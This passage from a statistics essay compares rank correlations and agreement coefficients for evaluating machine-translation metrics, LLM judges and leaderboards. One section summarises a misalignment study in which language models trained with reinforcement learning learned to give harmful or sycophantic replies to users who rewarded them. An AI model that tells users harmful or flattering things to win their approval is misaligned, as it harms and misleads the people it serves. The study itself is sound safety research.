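Researchers in machine translation have studied this problem most closely, because they need to know which automatic metrics, the programs that score translations, agree best with people. The yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics partly by how well they order different translations of the same segment, usually a sentence. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, count four versions of tau that WMT used between 2010 and 2022. The 2013 version was gamma under another name. The 2010 version, which WMT also used in several later years, counted a metric's tie as a mistake whenever people had preferred one translation. (Even a named version can vary. Their formula for a further one, tau-c, lacks the usual factor of 2, so their values are half of what standard software would give.)

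Ties had become common in both human and metric scores. In the 2022 data for English to German, human scores tied 53 per cent of pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Metrics that predict a decimal score almost never tied two translations, while those that count errors or use a language model's rating tied most pairs. The table below gives results for three of these metrics, with their ranks among 18. The last row is a dummy metric that ties everything.

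| Metric | Pairs it tied | Tau-b | 2010 version | Accuracy with calibrated ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.573 (6th) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (4th) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.605 (1st) |
| Dummy | 100% | 0.000 (17th) | −1.000 (18th) | 0.534 (18th) |

GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, is the best metric by tau-b and among the worst by the 2010 version of tau. The 2010 version is unfair to metrics that produce ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its score from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random choices add no information.

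A less obvious fault of tau-b is that it divides by zero when a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score. WMT left such segments out of the average, so MaTESe's average covered 773 segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 segments, Metric-X was ahead, at 0.296 to 0.281. A developer could exploit this exclusion. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few bands, hard segments dropped out and tau-b rose substantially.

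Their alternative is the share of all pairs that a metric gets right, where tying a pair that people also tied counts as right:

accuracy = (concordant pairs + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

Suppose people give six translations error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which matches the four-way tie but reverses the last two translations. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates all four tied translations. If matching ties count as correct, the first metric gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second gets nine. But tau-b is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77), and tau-a and gamma are both higher for the second metric.

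Accuracy alone would penalize metrics that never produce exact ties, so Deutsch and colleagues add "tie calibration". For each metric, a program tries different thresholds, treats any smaller difference in score as a tie, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This makes the comparison fairer but has two drawbacks. First, the best threshold may not carry over to new data. It changed little between two years of English–German data but a lot for Chinese–English, where the share of ties had risen from 23 to 41 per cent. Second, calibration sets a minimum score, since a useless metric can do as well as the dummy by tying everything. REUSE, a metric whose tau-b was negative, still had an accuracy of 0.534, so an accuracy of 0.605 is less impressive than it seems.

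Calibrated accuracy also counts a trivial preference as much as a large one. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested this with a decoy metric that scores a translation without access to the source text, so it can't detect most mistranslations. Calibrated accuracy ranked the decoy sixth of 26 metrics. Their replacement takes every pair of translations of the same segment and correlates the differences in human scores with the differences in the metric's scores. It ranked the decoy 16th. On earlier English–German data, it also ranked two further rounds of human scoring above every automatic metric, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This is good evidence for the new measure if we assume that a second person should agree with the first better than a program does. But a single extreme score can distort the new measure, unlike calibrated accuracy.

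*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT kept calibrated accuracy for individual segments in 2025. For ranking whole translation systems, where exact ties are rare, WMT used "soft pairwise accuracy", which rewards a metric when its confidence that one system beats another is close to the confidence calculated from the human scores.

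Ties probably explain one odd result from that year. Claude 4, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.833 on ranking systems, close to the best, but only 0.352 on segments. A dummy metric that reads only the source, and so gives every translation of it the same score, got 0.193, which implies that people tied about 19 per cent of pairs. Ordering every pair at random would then score about 0.40. A judge that ranks systems so well is unlikely to order single translations worse than chance, so it probably gave many of them the same score. Calibration wouldn't fix this, because it can merge close scores but can't separate equal ones. Lavie and colleagues mention harder and longer texts as possible reasons for the year's unusual results and call for more analysis.

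The field has not settled on one statistic. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition, uses tau-b for segments. WMT (2026) has added a separate task of detecting error-free translations, which tests directly for the most common kind of tie. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists metrics under several statistics. On Japanese–English data, one version of MetricX ranks sixth by Dilanni and Deutsch's measure but 25th by the average correlation within each translation system.

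Tau-b is a sensible default for comparing LLM judges of AI models, provided it is computed on the same items for every judge. Accuracy with ties is better when judges are also meant to recognise equally good answers.

### Leaderboards that list different models

In 2003, Ronald Fagin, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar showed how to compare top-k lists, which contain only the best k items, such as two leaderboards that each publish their top four models.

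| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1 | P | Q | R | S |
| Leaderboard 2 | Q | P | T | U |

A model missing from a top-four list must rank below the four models on it, so the list determines the order of nearly all 15 pairs.

| Pairs | What the lists imply | Distance added |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Opposite orders | 1 |
| P or Q with R, S, T or U (8 pairs) | P and Q are higher in both | 0 |
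| R or S with T or U (4 pairs) | Opposite orders, since each list has only one of the two | 4 |
| R with S, and T with U | One list gives no order | 2 × penalty |

The evaluator has to choose the penalty for the last row. A penalty of 0 assumes that the hidden order agrees with the visible one, and 1/2 treats both orders as equally likely. The Kendall distance is 5 with a penalty of 0 and 6 with a penalty of 1/2. Two top-four lists with no models in common would have distances of 16 and 22 respectively, and dividing by these gives normalised distances of 0.31 and 0.27.

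*An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) objects that the result depends on this penalty and on how many items the lists don't share. The effect is small here, but for two top-ten lists with nothing in common the distance would be 100 or 145, depending on the penalty. *An LSH Index for Computing Kendall's Tau over Top-k Lists* (2014) notes that these measures are also not true distances in the mathematical sense. With a penalty of 0, the top-two list P, Q is at distance 1 from P, R, which is at distance 2 from R, S. But P, Q is at distance 4 from R, S, which is more than the total of 3 through P, R. This matters little for comparing two leaderboards, but it can cause errors in methods that group many lists by similarity.

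The footrule version gives every missing model the same rank, usually k + 1. With missing models in fifth place, the footrule between the two leaderboards is 8, out of a maximum of 20. If ten models were eligible, missing models could instead be ranked 7.5, the average of places 5 to 10, and the footrule would be 18 out of 40. Sen, Salama and Quade (2011), in *Spearman's footrule*, prefer k + 1 because it gives the smallest distance possible when missing items rank below the listed ones.

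They also derive the average footrule for unrelated lists, which depends on how many models were eligible. For top-four lists with missing models placed fifth, the average is 14 with ten candidates and 19.4 with a hundred. A footrule of 8 is therefore better than chance in both cases, but by a wider margin with a hundred candidates.

All these distances assume that missing models did worse, which is often false for AI leaderboards, where a model may be missing because nobody tested it. *Exact Bounds of Spearman's footrule in the Presence of Missing Data (2025)* avoids this assumption by finding the smallest and largest footrule that the missing ranks allow. If one leaderboard ranks P, Q, R and S in that order and another tested only P, Q and R, also in that order, the footrule is 0 if S would have come last and 6 if S would have come first. The maximum for four models is 8, so one missing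 model leaves a range of possible values that spans three quarters of the scale.

The usual shortcut is to compare only the models tested on both leaderboards. This is fair if the question is only about those models, but it may leave very few pairs. In the top-four example, only P and Q are on both lists, so tau is −1 based on a single pair.

### Giving more weight to the top

Suppose one judge ranks ten models exactly as experts do, except for swapping the first and second, while another swaps only the ninth and tenth. Each judge has one discordant pair out of 45, so both have a tau of 0.956. They also have the same footrule (2) and rho (0.988). But only the first judge would mislead a company that wants to deploy the best model. Mistakes at the top also deserve attention because errors tend to be concentrated among the best models, as a later section discusses.

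One remedy is to give steps near the top more weight. *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings* (Chen, Li and Feng, 2012) presents the simplest version. The evaluator sets a weight for each step between neighbouring ranks, and each model adds to the footrule the total weight of the steps between its ranks in the two rankings. With ten models and weights of 1, 1/2, ..., 1/9 from top to bottom, swapping the top two models gives a distance of 2, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.22. A full reversal gives the maximum distance, 12.9.

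Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, had earlier proposed position-weighted versions of the footrule and the Kendall distance. Each model gets a weight equal to the average cost of the steps between its two ranks, or 1 if it hasn't moved. Each discordant pair then adds the product of its two models' weights to the Kendall distance. With the same costs as before, swapping the top two models adds 1 × 1 = 1, while swapping the bottom two adds 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81. Multiplying the weights turns a ninefold difference in cost into an 81-fold difference in distance, so an evaluator should try a few simple cases before relying on a set of costs.

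Chen and colleagues found a more serious problem with this version of the footrule. Suppose there are three models, and the step between first and second counts as 3 while the step between second and third counts as 2. Moving the top model to the bottom gives a distance of 25, but reversing the whole ranking gives only 17.5, because the reversal leaves the middle model in place and its weight drops to 1. The weighted Kendall distance has the same flaw, giving 12.5 for the move and 11.25 for the reversal.

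Kumar and Vassilvitskii's method also lets the evaluator weight each discordant pair in proportion to how different the two models are, which may be more useful for AI models. If the difference is the gap between their scores, swapping two nearly equal models adds almost nothing to the distance, wherever they are in the ranking. This would have helped in the study of code models, where two nearly equal models traded first place.

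Average-precision correlation, which Emine Yilmaz, Javed Aslam and Stephen Robertson proposed in 2008, doesn't require the evaluator to choose weights. For each model below first place in the judge's ranking, we find the share of the models above it that the experts also put above it. We then average these shares, double the result and subtract 1, as when converting a share of correct pairs into tau. One misordered pair lowers the second-place model's share from 1 to 0, but lowers the tenth-place model's share by only one ninth. The evaluator has to decide which ranking is the reference, because exchanging the two can change the result. The emphasis on the top is fixed, so nobody can tune it, but it may not suit the evaluator's needs.

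Rank-biased overlap, which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced in 2010, compares the sets of models at the top of each list. If A₁ is the share of the top one that the lists have in common, A₂ the share of the top two, and so on, then

rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

The user chooses p, the "persistence", between 0 and 1. It is the probability that an imagined reader, starting at the top, continues from each place to the next. This reader looks at ten places on average if p is 0.9 and two if p is 0.5. The table compares the two judges. Its values for rank-biased overlap assume that the lists agree beyond tenth place.

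| Measure | First and second swapped | Ninth and tenth swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Average-precision correlation | 0.778 | 0.975 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.9998 |

When p is 0.5, one swap at the top halves the score. The same mistake can look minor or severe depending on p, so an evaluator should choose p before seeing the results.

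Rank-biased overlap also works for lists that contain different models, but it then requires a guess about the unseen places. For the two top-four leaderboards above, agreement at the first four depths accounts for only 34 per cent of the weight when p is 0.9. The usual estimate, which assumes that the overlap at the last visible place continues, is 0.51. Corsi and Urbano also describe how to compute upper and lower bounds, which are worth reporting for lists this short.

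Tau averages 0 for unrelated rankings of the same models, but rank-biased overlap is higher. With p at 0.9, random rankings of ten models average 0.65, and even an exact reversal gets 0.51, because any two complete rankings contain the same ten models by the end. Webber and colleagues designed the measure for search results, where the lists are long and may share few items. For a fixed set of ten models, average-precision correlation is easier to interpret, because its average for random rankings is 0. An evaluator who only wants to deploy one model can report where the judge's first choice stands in the experts' ranking.

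## Choosing between an agreement coefficient and a rank correlation

In the earlier example, annotators A and B rated one answer from each of four chatbots for harm, and B was always one point harsher.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Annotator B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The annotators agree perfectly by Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau (both 1), fairly well by ordinal alpha (0.73) and worse than chance by nominal alpha (−0.12).

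Rho is 1 because it ranks each annotator's ratings separately, so both sets of ratings become 1, 2, 3, 4 and B's extra point disappears. Tau is 1 because A and B put all six pairs of answers in the same order.

Ordinal alpha ranks all eight ratings in one pool. The single 1 gets rank 1, the two 2s get 2.5, the 3s get 4.5, the 4s get 6.5 and the single 5 gets 8. The two ratings of each answer are 1.5 or 2 ranks apart, and the squared differences average 3.125. The average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the pool is 11.57, so alpha is 1 − 3.125/11.57 = 0.73.

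Nominal alpha depends only on exact matches, and A and B have none. Two ratings drawn at random would match 3 times in 28, so A and B agree less often than by chance.

These figures don't contradict one another. Rho and tau show whether A and B put the answers in the same order. Nominal alpha shows whether they give the same ratings. Ordinal alpha compares the distance between two ratings of the same answer with the distance between ratings of different answers.

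The next table makes B harsher still, on a seven-point scale, while A's ratings stay at 1, 2, 3, 4.

| B's ratings | Rho and tau | Ordinal alpha | Nominal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.12 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | −0.19 | −0.04 |

Only ordinal alpha keeps falling as the offset grows. Nominal alpha rises slightly after the first step because A and B have fewer rating values in common, so chance matches become rarer. How far ordinal alpha drops also depends on how much the answers differ from one another. If A gave 1, 3, 5, 7 and B gave 2, 4, 6, 8, the offset would still be one point, but ordinal alpha would be 0.92.

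### When an offset changes the order

For an evaluator who needs just the order of the items, an offset between annotators is harmless only if the same annotators rate every item. Evaluators often divide the items among annotators to save money, and the offset can then change the order.

In the third row of the table, B is two points harsher. If B rates answers 1 and 3 and A rates answers 2 and 4, the combined ratings are 3, 2, 5, 4. Both annotators would have put the answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but the combined ratings put answer 2 before answer 1 and answer 4 before answer 3. Compared with the order both annotators agree on, the combined ratings have a rho of only 0.6 and a tau of 0.33. If A and B had rated the same answers in a trial, the problem would have been clear from their ordinal alpha of 0.21, but not from their rho of 1.

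*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures for language data, cites such offsets as a reason to treat correlations as evidence of association rather than strict reliability. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) makes a similar distinction after reviewing 13 studies that correlated LLM judges' scores with those of medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Even a correlation of 0.94 doesn't show that a judge and a clinician would pass the same answers.

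### When the data are already ranks

Agreement coefficients and rank correlations give almost the same value when annotators rank the items directly, because each annotator uses every rank once and so can't be harsher overall than another. Hayes and Krippendorff say ordinal alpha equals Spearman's rho when there are two annotators and no ties. This is nearly right, and the exact relation is easy to derive.

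Suppose two annotators rank N items without ties. The pool contains every rank twice, so neighbouring ranks are all equally far apart, and ordinal alpha equals interval alpha computed on the ranks. Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between an item's two ranks:

observed disagreement = sum of squares / N

Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two ranks drawn from the pool without putting the first one back. For two copies of the numbers from 1 to N, this is

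expected disagreement = N(N² − 1) / (3(2N − 1))

Rearranging the formula for rho gives

sum of squares = (1 − rho) × N(N² − 1) / 6

Observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement is therefore (1 − rho) × (2N − 1)/(2N). Subtracting this from 1 gives

alpha = rho + (1 − rho)/(2N)

Suppose two rankings of five models differ only in that first is swapped with second and third with fourth. The squared rank differences sum to 4, so rho is 0.8. Observed disagreement is 4/5 = 0.8 and expected disagreement is 120/27 = 4.44, so alpha is 1 − 0.8/4.44 = 0.82. The formula gives the same result, since 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82.

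| Rho | Ordinal alpha, 5 items | Ordinal alpha, 10 items | Ordinal alpha, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.801 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.99 |

The third row shows that alpha averages slightly more than 0 for random rankings, because they agree slightly more than alpha's chance level. Two random rankings of N items give an item the same rank one time in N. Two draws from the pooled ranks match only one time in 2N − 1, because the first draw leaves only one copy of its rank in the pool. The difference hardly matters with ten or more items, so reporting both coefficients for direct rankings adds almost nothing.

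Converting ratings into ranks can hide an offset, though. If an analyst ranks A's ratings and B's ratings separately and then computes ordinal alpha on the ranks, the first example gives 1 instead of 0.73. The software still labels the result "ordinal alpha", so a paper should state whether its annotators gave ranks or the analyst derived them from ratings.

### Kendall's W for several rankers

Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, summarises agreement among any number of rankers. It starts from the sum of the ranks that each item received. If the rankers agree completely, these sums are as spread out as they can be. If the rankers contradict one another, the sums are close together. W is the variance of the sums divided by its largest possible value. For m rankers and N items without ties,

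W = 12 × (sum of squared deviations of the rank sums from their mean) / (m² × N(N² − 1))

The earlier example of five models had three rankings, one from experts and one from each of two LLM judges.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Judge B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 11 |

The sums average 9, and their squared deviations add up to 10, so W is 120/1,080, or 0.11. The three pairwise rhos are 0.2, −0.6 and −0.6, which average −0.33, so this W does not indicate even slight agreement.

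W looks better because it can't be negative. The variance of a sum is made up of each ranking's own variance and the covariances between rankings. Each ranking's own variance counts towards W even if the rankings have nothing in common. Since all the rankings have the same variance,

W = (1 + (m − 1) × average rho) / m

or, the other way round,

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Random rankings have an average rho of 0 however many rankers there are, but their W averages 1/m for m rankers, which is 0.5 for two, 0.25 for four and 0.1 for ten. A value of W therefore means little without the number of rankers. Ordinal alpha for m rankers is also close to the average rho, which it exceeds by (1 − average rho)/(mN).

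The conversion is useful when a paper reports W alongside other coefficients. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) wanted an LLM judge that would score automatically written data reports as people would. They tried three judging prompts on two datasets. For each combination, they picked five reports spread from the judge's lowest score to its highest, and four annotators with data science experience compared them in pairs. On a dataset of academic publications, the strictest judge had an average rho of 0.60 with the annotators, and W among the annotators was 0.59.

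The two figures are close, but a W of 0.59 among four rankers corresponds to an average rho of only 0.45. Across all six sets of reports, W ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, which corresponds to an average rho of about 0.35 to 0.53. Gan and colleagues call the agreement behind their chosen judge relatively strong. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since four people ordering five reports at random would produce an average W of 0.25 (standard deviation 0.15). The judge apparently matched the annotators better than they matched one another. This can happen if the judge follows the preferences they share, but five reports are too few to establish it.

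### An ordinal alpha of 0.70 on ranks

*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) had psychologists rank AI-written counselling dialogues from four datasets, one of them the study's own. The researchers matched dialogues about similar problems to make 100 sets of four. Two of the four psychologists, all co-authors, ranked the dialogues in each set from 1 to 4 on several criteria. Ordinal alpha on the ranks ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.70.

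Because the psychologists gave ranks, this alpha nearly equals the average rho between the two rankings of each set. For four items, swapping two neighbours gives a rho of 0.8, and swapping first with second and third with fourth gives 0.6. An alpha of 0.70 therefore means that two psychologists typically differed by between one and two swaps of neighbours. It doesn't show whether they thought the dialogues were good. The same rankings would give the same alpha even if one psychologist considered all four dialogues excellent and the other considered them all poor.

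Most of this agreement comes from one dataset, MAGneT. Its dialogues had average ranks between 3.97 and 3.99, so the psychologists put them last nearly every time. If two people always put the same dialogue last and order the other three at random, their average rho is 0.6. Assuming that MAGneT was always last, the average rho for the other three datasets is 1 − 2.5 × (1 − alpha).

| Criterion | Ordinal alpha, four datasets | Approximate average rho without MAGneT |
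|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Counsellor competence | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Authenticity | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Conversational flow | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The true values are probably slightly higher, because part of the disagreement came from the few sets in which MAGneT wasn't last. But they are still far below 0.70. Mandal and colleagues say that when one expert judged their dataset best for a session, "others tended to agree". This is doubtful for specificity, where their dataset and its closest competitor had almost the same average rank (1.79 and 1.84). When one item is obviously last, agreement on the remaining items is worth reporting separately.

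### Studies that report both kinds of measure

When annotators give ratings, a gap between rho and alpha can show that they agree on the order of the items but not on the level of the scores. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* is a good example because it computes both coefficients the same way for people and for an LLM judge. The researchers trained 11 language models in three simulated settings where a model could please some users by giving harmful or sycophantic replies. GPT-4.1 mini scored how harmful or sycophantic each reply was.

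The researchers validated the scores on the 150 responses that three of them had rated. They held out one annotator at a time and compared both that annotator's rating and the judge's score with the average of the other two annotators' ratings. The alphas are interval alphas, and each rho is an average over the three held-out annotators.

| | Alpha: annotator | Alpha: judge | Rho: annotator | Rho: judge |
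|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Therapy Talk | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| Action Advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| Political QA | 0.767 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.849 |

Over all the responses, the judge has a slightly lower alpha than a held-out annotator and a slightly higher rho, but these differences are too small to mean much by themselves. In the last two rows, the judge's rho is 0.849 in both settings, while its alpha is 0.640 for Action Advice and 0.844 for Political QA. On Action Advice, its scores averaged 2.5 on the five-point scale and the annotators' averaged 3.3. On Political QA, the averages were nearly equal. The judge ordered the responses equally well in both settings, but on Action Advice it rated them less harmful than the annotators did.

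The researchers conclude that the judge can track changes in harm but that readers shouldn't rely on its absolute scores. Their main measure is the difference between scores for users who reward harmful replies and scores for users who don't, and they argue that a constant offset cancels out of this difference. That is correct, but the offset may not be constant. The judge can't score a harmless reply below the bottom of the scale, so the offset is probably smaller for harmless replies, which would make the judge understate the difference. The validation data are too limited to test this, because only 8 of the 150 responses were to users who don't reward harmful replies.

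The gap between the coefficients is wider in *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation. Five LLM judges had pairwise rhos of 0.86 to 0.93, but their ordinal alpha was only 0.659. Adding two Gemini judges lowered alpha to 0.535. The study deliberately used a minimal scoring rubric, which probably allowed some judges to score consistently higher than others.

*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest selection of measures. Eight language models estimated how much of each task in British civil service jobs current AI could do, scoring 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements on a scale of 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

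| Measure | Value | Does a difference in level lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal alpha, all eight models | 0.673 | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | 0.687 | Yes |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, average over pairs | 0.693 | Yes |
| Tau-b, average over pairs | 0.647 | No |
| Spearman's rho, average over pairs | 0.76 | No |

The first three values are close because all three measures penalize large differences heavily and count a difference in level as disagreement. Rho is higher, and Ledingham and colleagues infer that the models agree more on the order of the tasks than on the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounts for a noticeable part of the disagreement, since alpha rises to 0.719 without it.

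Tau-b is the lowest value in the table, although it also ignores differences in level. This doesn't contradict the inference, because tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data. In the earlier comparison of code models, tau was 0.73 and rho was 0.90. Comparing tau with alpha could therefore suggest the opposite conclusion, so a comparison of order with level should use rho and alpha, which are nearly equal when there is no difference in level.

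Some of the disagreement comes from how the models interpreted the instructions rather than from differences in their overall score level. On the most disputed tasks, mainly clerical work in junior jobs, about half the models gave scores near zero and the rest gave high ones, typically because they differed on whether a task required a person to be physically present. Such disagreements lower rho as well as alpha.

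Different results in the study depend on different kinds of agreement. The researchers use quartiles to group jobs, so adding the same amount to every score would leave the groups unchanged, and rho is the more relevant figure. But they also multiply salaries by scores to estimate that AI could technically do work worth £7.5 billion out of a £21.1 billion salary bill, and that estimate depends on how high the scores are. Earlier versions of two of the models scored tasks about 0.1 lower, and a drop of 0.1 in every score would cut the estimate by about £2.1 billion.

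Using different coefficients for human annotators and LLM judges also makes it hard to tell whether a judge is as good as a person. *SocialPersona* (2026), which tests how well chatbots adapt to a user's social-media history, reports ordinal alpha among three human annotators but Spearman's rho between their average score and each LLM judge. Rating every item a point too high would not change a judge's rho, but an annotator who did the same would lower alpha. The judge also benefits from being compared with the average of three people, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. Rho suits the study's purpose of comparing models, but a fair comparison of judge and human would hold out one annotator at a time, as the misalignment study did.

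### Matching the measure to the use

James's guide chooses measures mainly by the type of data, the number of annotators and whether ratings are missing. This rules out many mistakes, but it leaves open what to do with ratings from 1 to 5, which an evaluator might compare with a cut-off, average or merely sort. (One detail of the guide is also wrong. James says that nominal alpha equals Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels, but it is Scott's pi that alpha approaches. In the earlier example of a lenient and a strict annotator, alpha is 0.05 and kappa is 0.20.)

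When an evaluator applies a cut-off to ratings, the appropriate measure is alpha computed on the resulting decisions, as in the newspaper example. For A and B in the first example, a cut-off of 4 gives an alpha of 0.53, well below their rho of 1 and ordinal alpha of 0.73.

Averaging ratings treats the steps between scale points as equal, so the measure used for averaged ratings should too. The intraclass correlation is convenient here because it has versions for one annotator's ratings and for the average of several. James lists six versions. The four below, with values for the first example, matter most when all annotators rate the same items.

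| Version | What it applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) | One annotator, counting offsets as disagreement | 0.77 |
| ICC(2,k) | The average of k annotators, counting offsets as disagreement | 0.87 |
| ICC(3,1) | One annotator, ignoring offsets | 1 |
| ICC(3,k) | The average of k annotators, ignoring offsets | 1 |

The last version is equivalent to Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient from psychological testing that readers can confuse with Krippendorff's. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement but accept it for the reliability of an average. Ignoring offsets is reasonable if the same annotators rate every item, since the offsets then shift every item's average by the same amount. If different annotators rate different models, an offset can look like a difference between the models, so the evaluator needs the first or second version.

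An average can be reliable even when individual annotators are not. Fifteen specialists in AI tools scored 71 of the tasks in the study by Ledingham and colleagues, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.361. Across repeated random splits of the specialists into groups of eight and seven, the two groups' average scores had a mean correlation of 0.89. For the eight models, an ICC(2,1) of 0.687 implies an ICC(2,k) of about 0.95. But averaging only removes errors that differ between annotators, so an error that all eight models share would remain.

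Specialists don't fully agree on these choices. In *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, an expert panel on health measurement preferred intraclass correlations for continuous scores. Only 67 per cent of the panel backed weighted kappa for ordinal scores, partly because its values are hard to interpret and depend on how common each outcome is.

Alpha is a poor fit for comparing two leaderboards, even though its value would be close to rho. Alpha measures reliability, which concerns repeated attempts to record the same thing under the same instructions. A coding leaderboard and a safety leaderboard measure different things, so a difference between their rankings needn't be an error in either.

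The table applies once the evaluator has decided how the data will be used. If the ratings have several uses, each use needs its own measure.

| Use | Fitting measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings compared with a cut-off | Nominal alpha on the resulting decisions, with the count of each decision | Only disagreements that cross the cut-off change a decision |
| Ratings averaged into scores | Interval alpha or ICC(2,1) for one annotator, ICC(2,k) for the average | Averaging treats the steps as equal, and the average is usually more reliable than one annotator |
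| Ratings used only to order items | Tau-b or rho if every annotator rates every item, otherwise ordinal alpha from a trial on shared items | An offset leaves the order unchanged only when the same annotators rate everything |
| Direct rankings | Rho for two rankers, average rho for more | Rankings contain no offset, and the chance level doesn't depend on the number of rankers, as it does for W |
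| Two leaderboards | Tau, or a top-weighted measure if only the best models matter | Tau converts directly into the share of pairs that both leaderboards order alike |

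## Does agreement on labels carry over to the ranking of models?

Alpha and kappa computed on individual answers do not show whether different annotators' labels would rank the models in the same order. Annotators can disagree about many answers and still produce the same ranking, or agree on nearly all of them and produce different rankings.

### Random errors and errors that favour one model

Suppose people label answers from two chatbots, P and Q, and call 20 per cent of P's answers and 30 per cent of Q's harmful. Two LLM judges label the same answers. Judge A mislabels 30 per cent of them at random. Judge B's only mistake is to miss two in five of Q's harmful answers, perhaps because the same company trained B and Q.

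| | P's answers labelled harmful | Q's answers labelled harmful | Labels matching people's | Alpha with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | | |
| Judge A | 38% | 42% | 70% | 0.32 |
| Judge B | 20% | 18% | 94% | 0.83 |

Judge A has a low alpha but puts the chatbots in the right order. A's random mistakes pull both chatbots' rates towards 50 per cent, which narrows the gap from 10 points to 4 but doesn't reverse it. In a small sample, chance can still reverse the order. A would order the chatbots correctly about 70 per cent of the time with 100 answers from each, and about 97 per cent of the time with 1,000 from each.

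Judge B has a high alpha but puts the chatbots in the wrong order. A larger sample would not fix this, because B would still miss the same share of Q's harmful answers.

A simple formula covers both cases:

measured gap between two models = true gap + difference between the judge's average errors on them

Judge A overstates the harmful share by 18 points for P and 12 for Q, so the gap (Q minus P) shrinks by 6 points. Judge B is right about P but understates Q by 12 points, so a gap of 10 points becomes −2 and the ranking reverses. An offset that is the same for every model cancels out, as in the previous section.

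Evaluators can therefore learn more about a ranking from the judge's average error on each model than from a single alpha. To measure these errors, they need human labels for a sample of each model's answers.

### The search-engine studies

Researchers who test search engines faced this problem long before LLM judges existed. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, annotators decide which documents are relevant to each query. The organisers then score search systems by how well they find those documents. People often disagree about relevance, so different annotators might have produced a different winner.

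Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), tested this on two TREC collections. Each query already had labels from one annotator, and two more people labelled a sample of its documents. Choosing one of the three annotators for each query gives 3^m possible sets of labels for m queries, and Voorhees ranked the systems under a large sample of these sets. Two annotators agreed on only around 40 per cent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. The rankings nevertheless had an average tau of about 0.89, according to Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*.

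Rankings agreed even more closely in a similar test on question-answering systems. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average tau of 0.963, or about 15 reversed pairs of systems, between rankings that each used a single judge's labels.

The order of the systems stays stable in these studies for two reasons. Each system's score is an average over many queries, so an odd decision about one document has little effect. And an unusually strict annotator lowers the scores of all the systems together.

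Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment with modern search systems and a four-grade scale. Eight researchers relabelled passages for the 43 queries of a 2019 TREC collection, two to a query. Cohen's kappa between the new and original labels was only 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades and about 0.3 on relevant versus not relevant. But tau between the system rankings was 0.88 using only the new labels and 0.90 using random mixtures of old and new.

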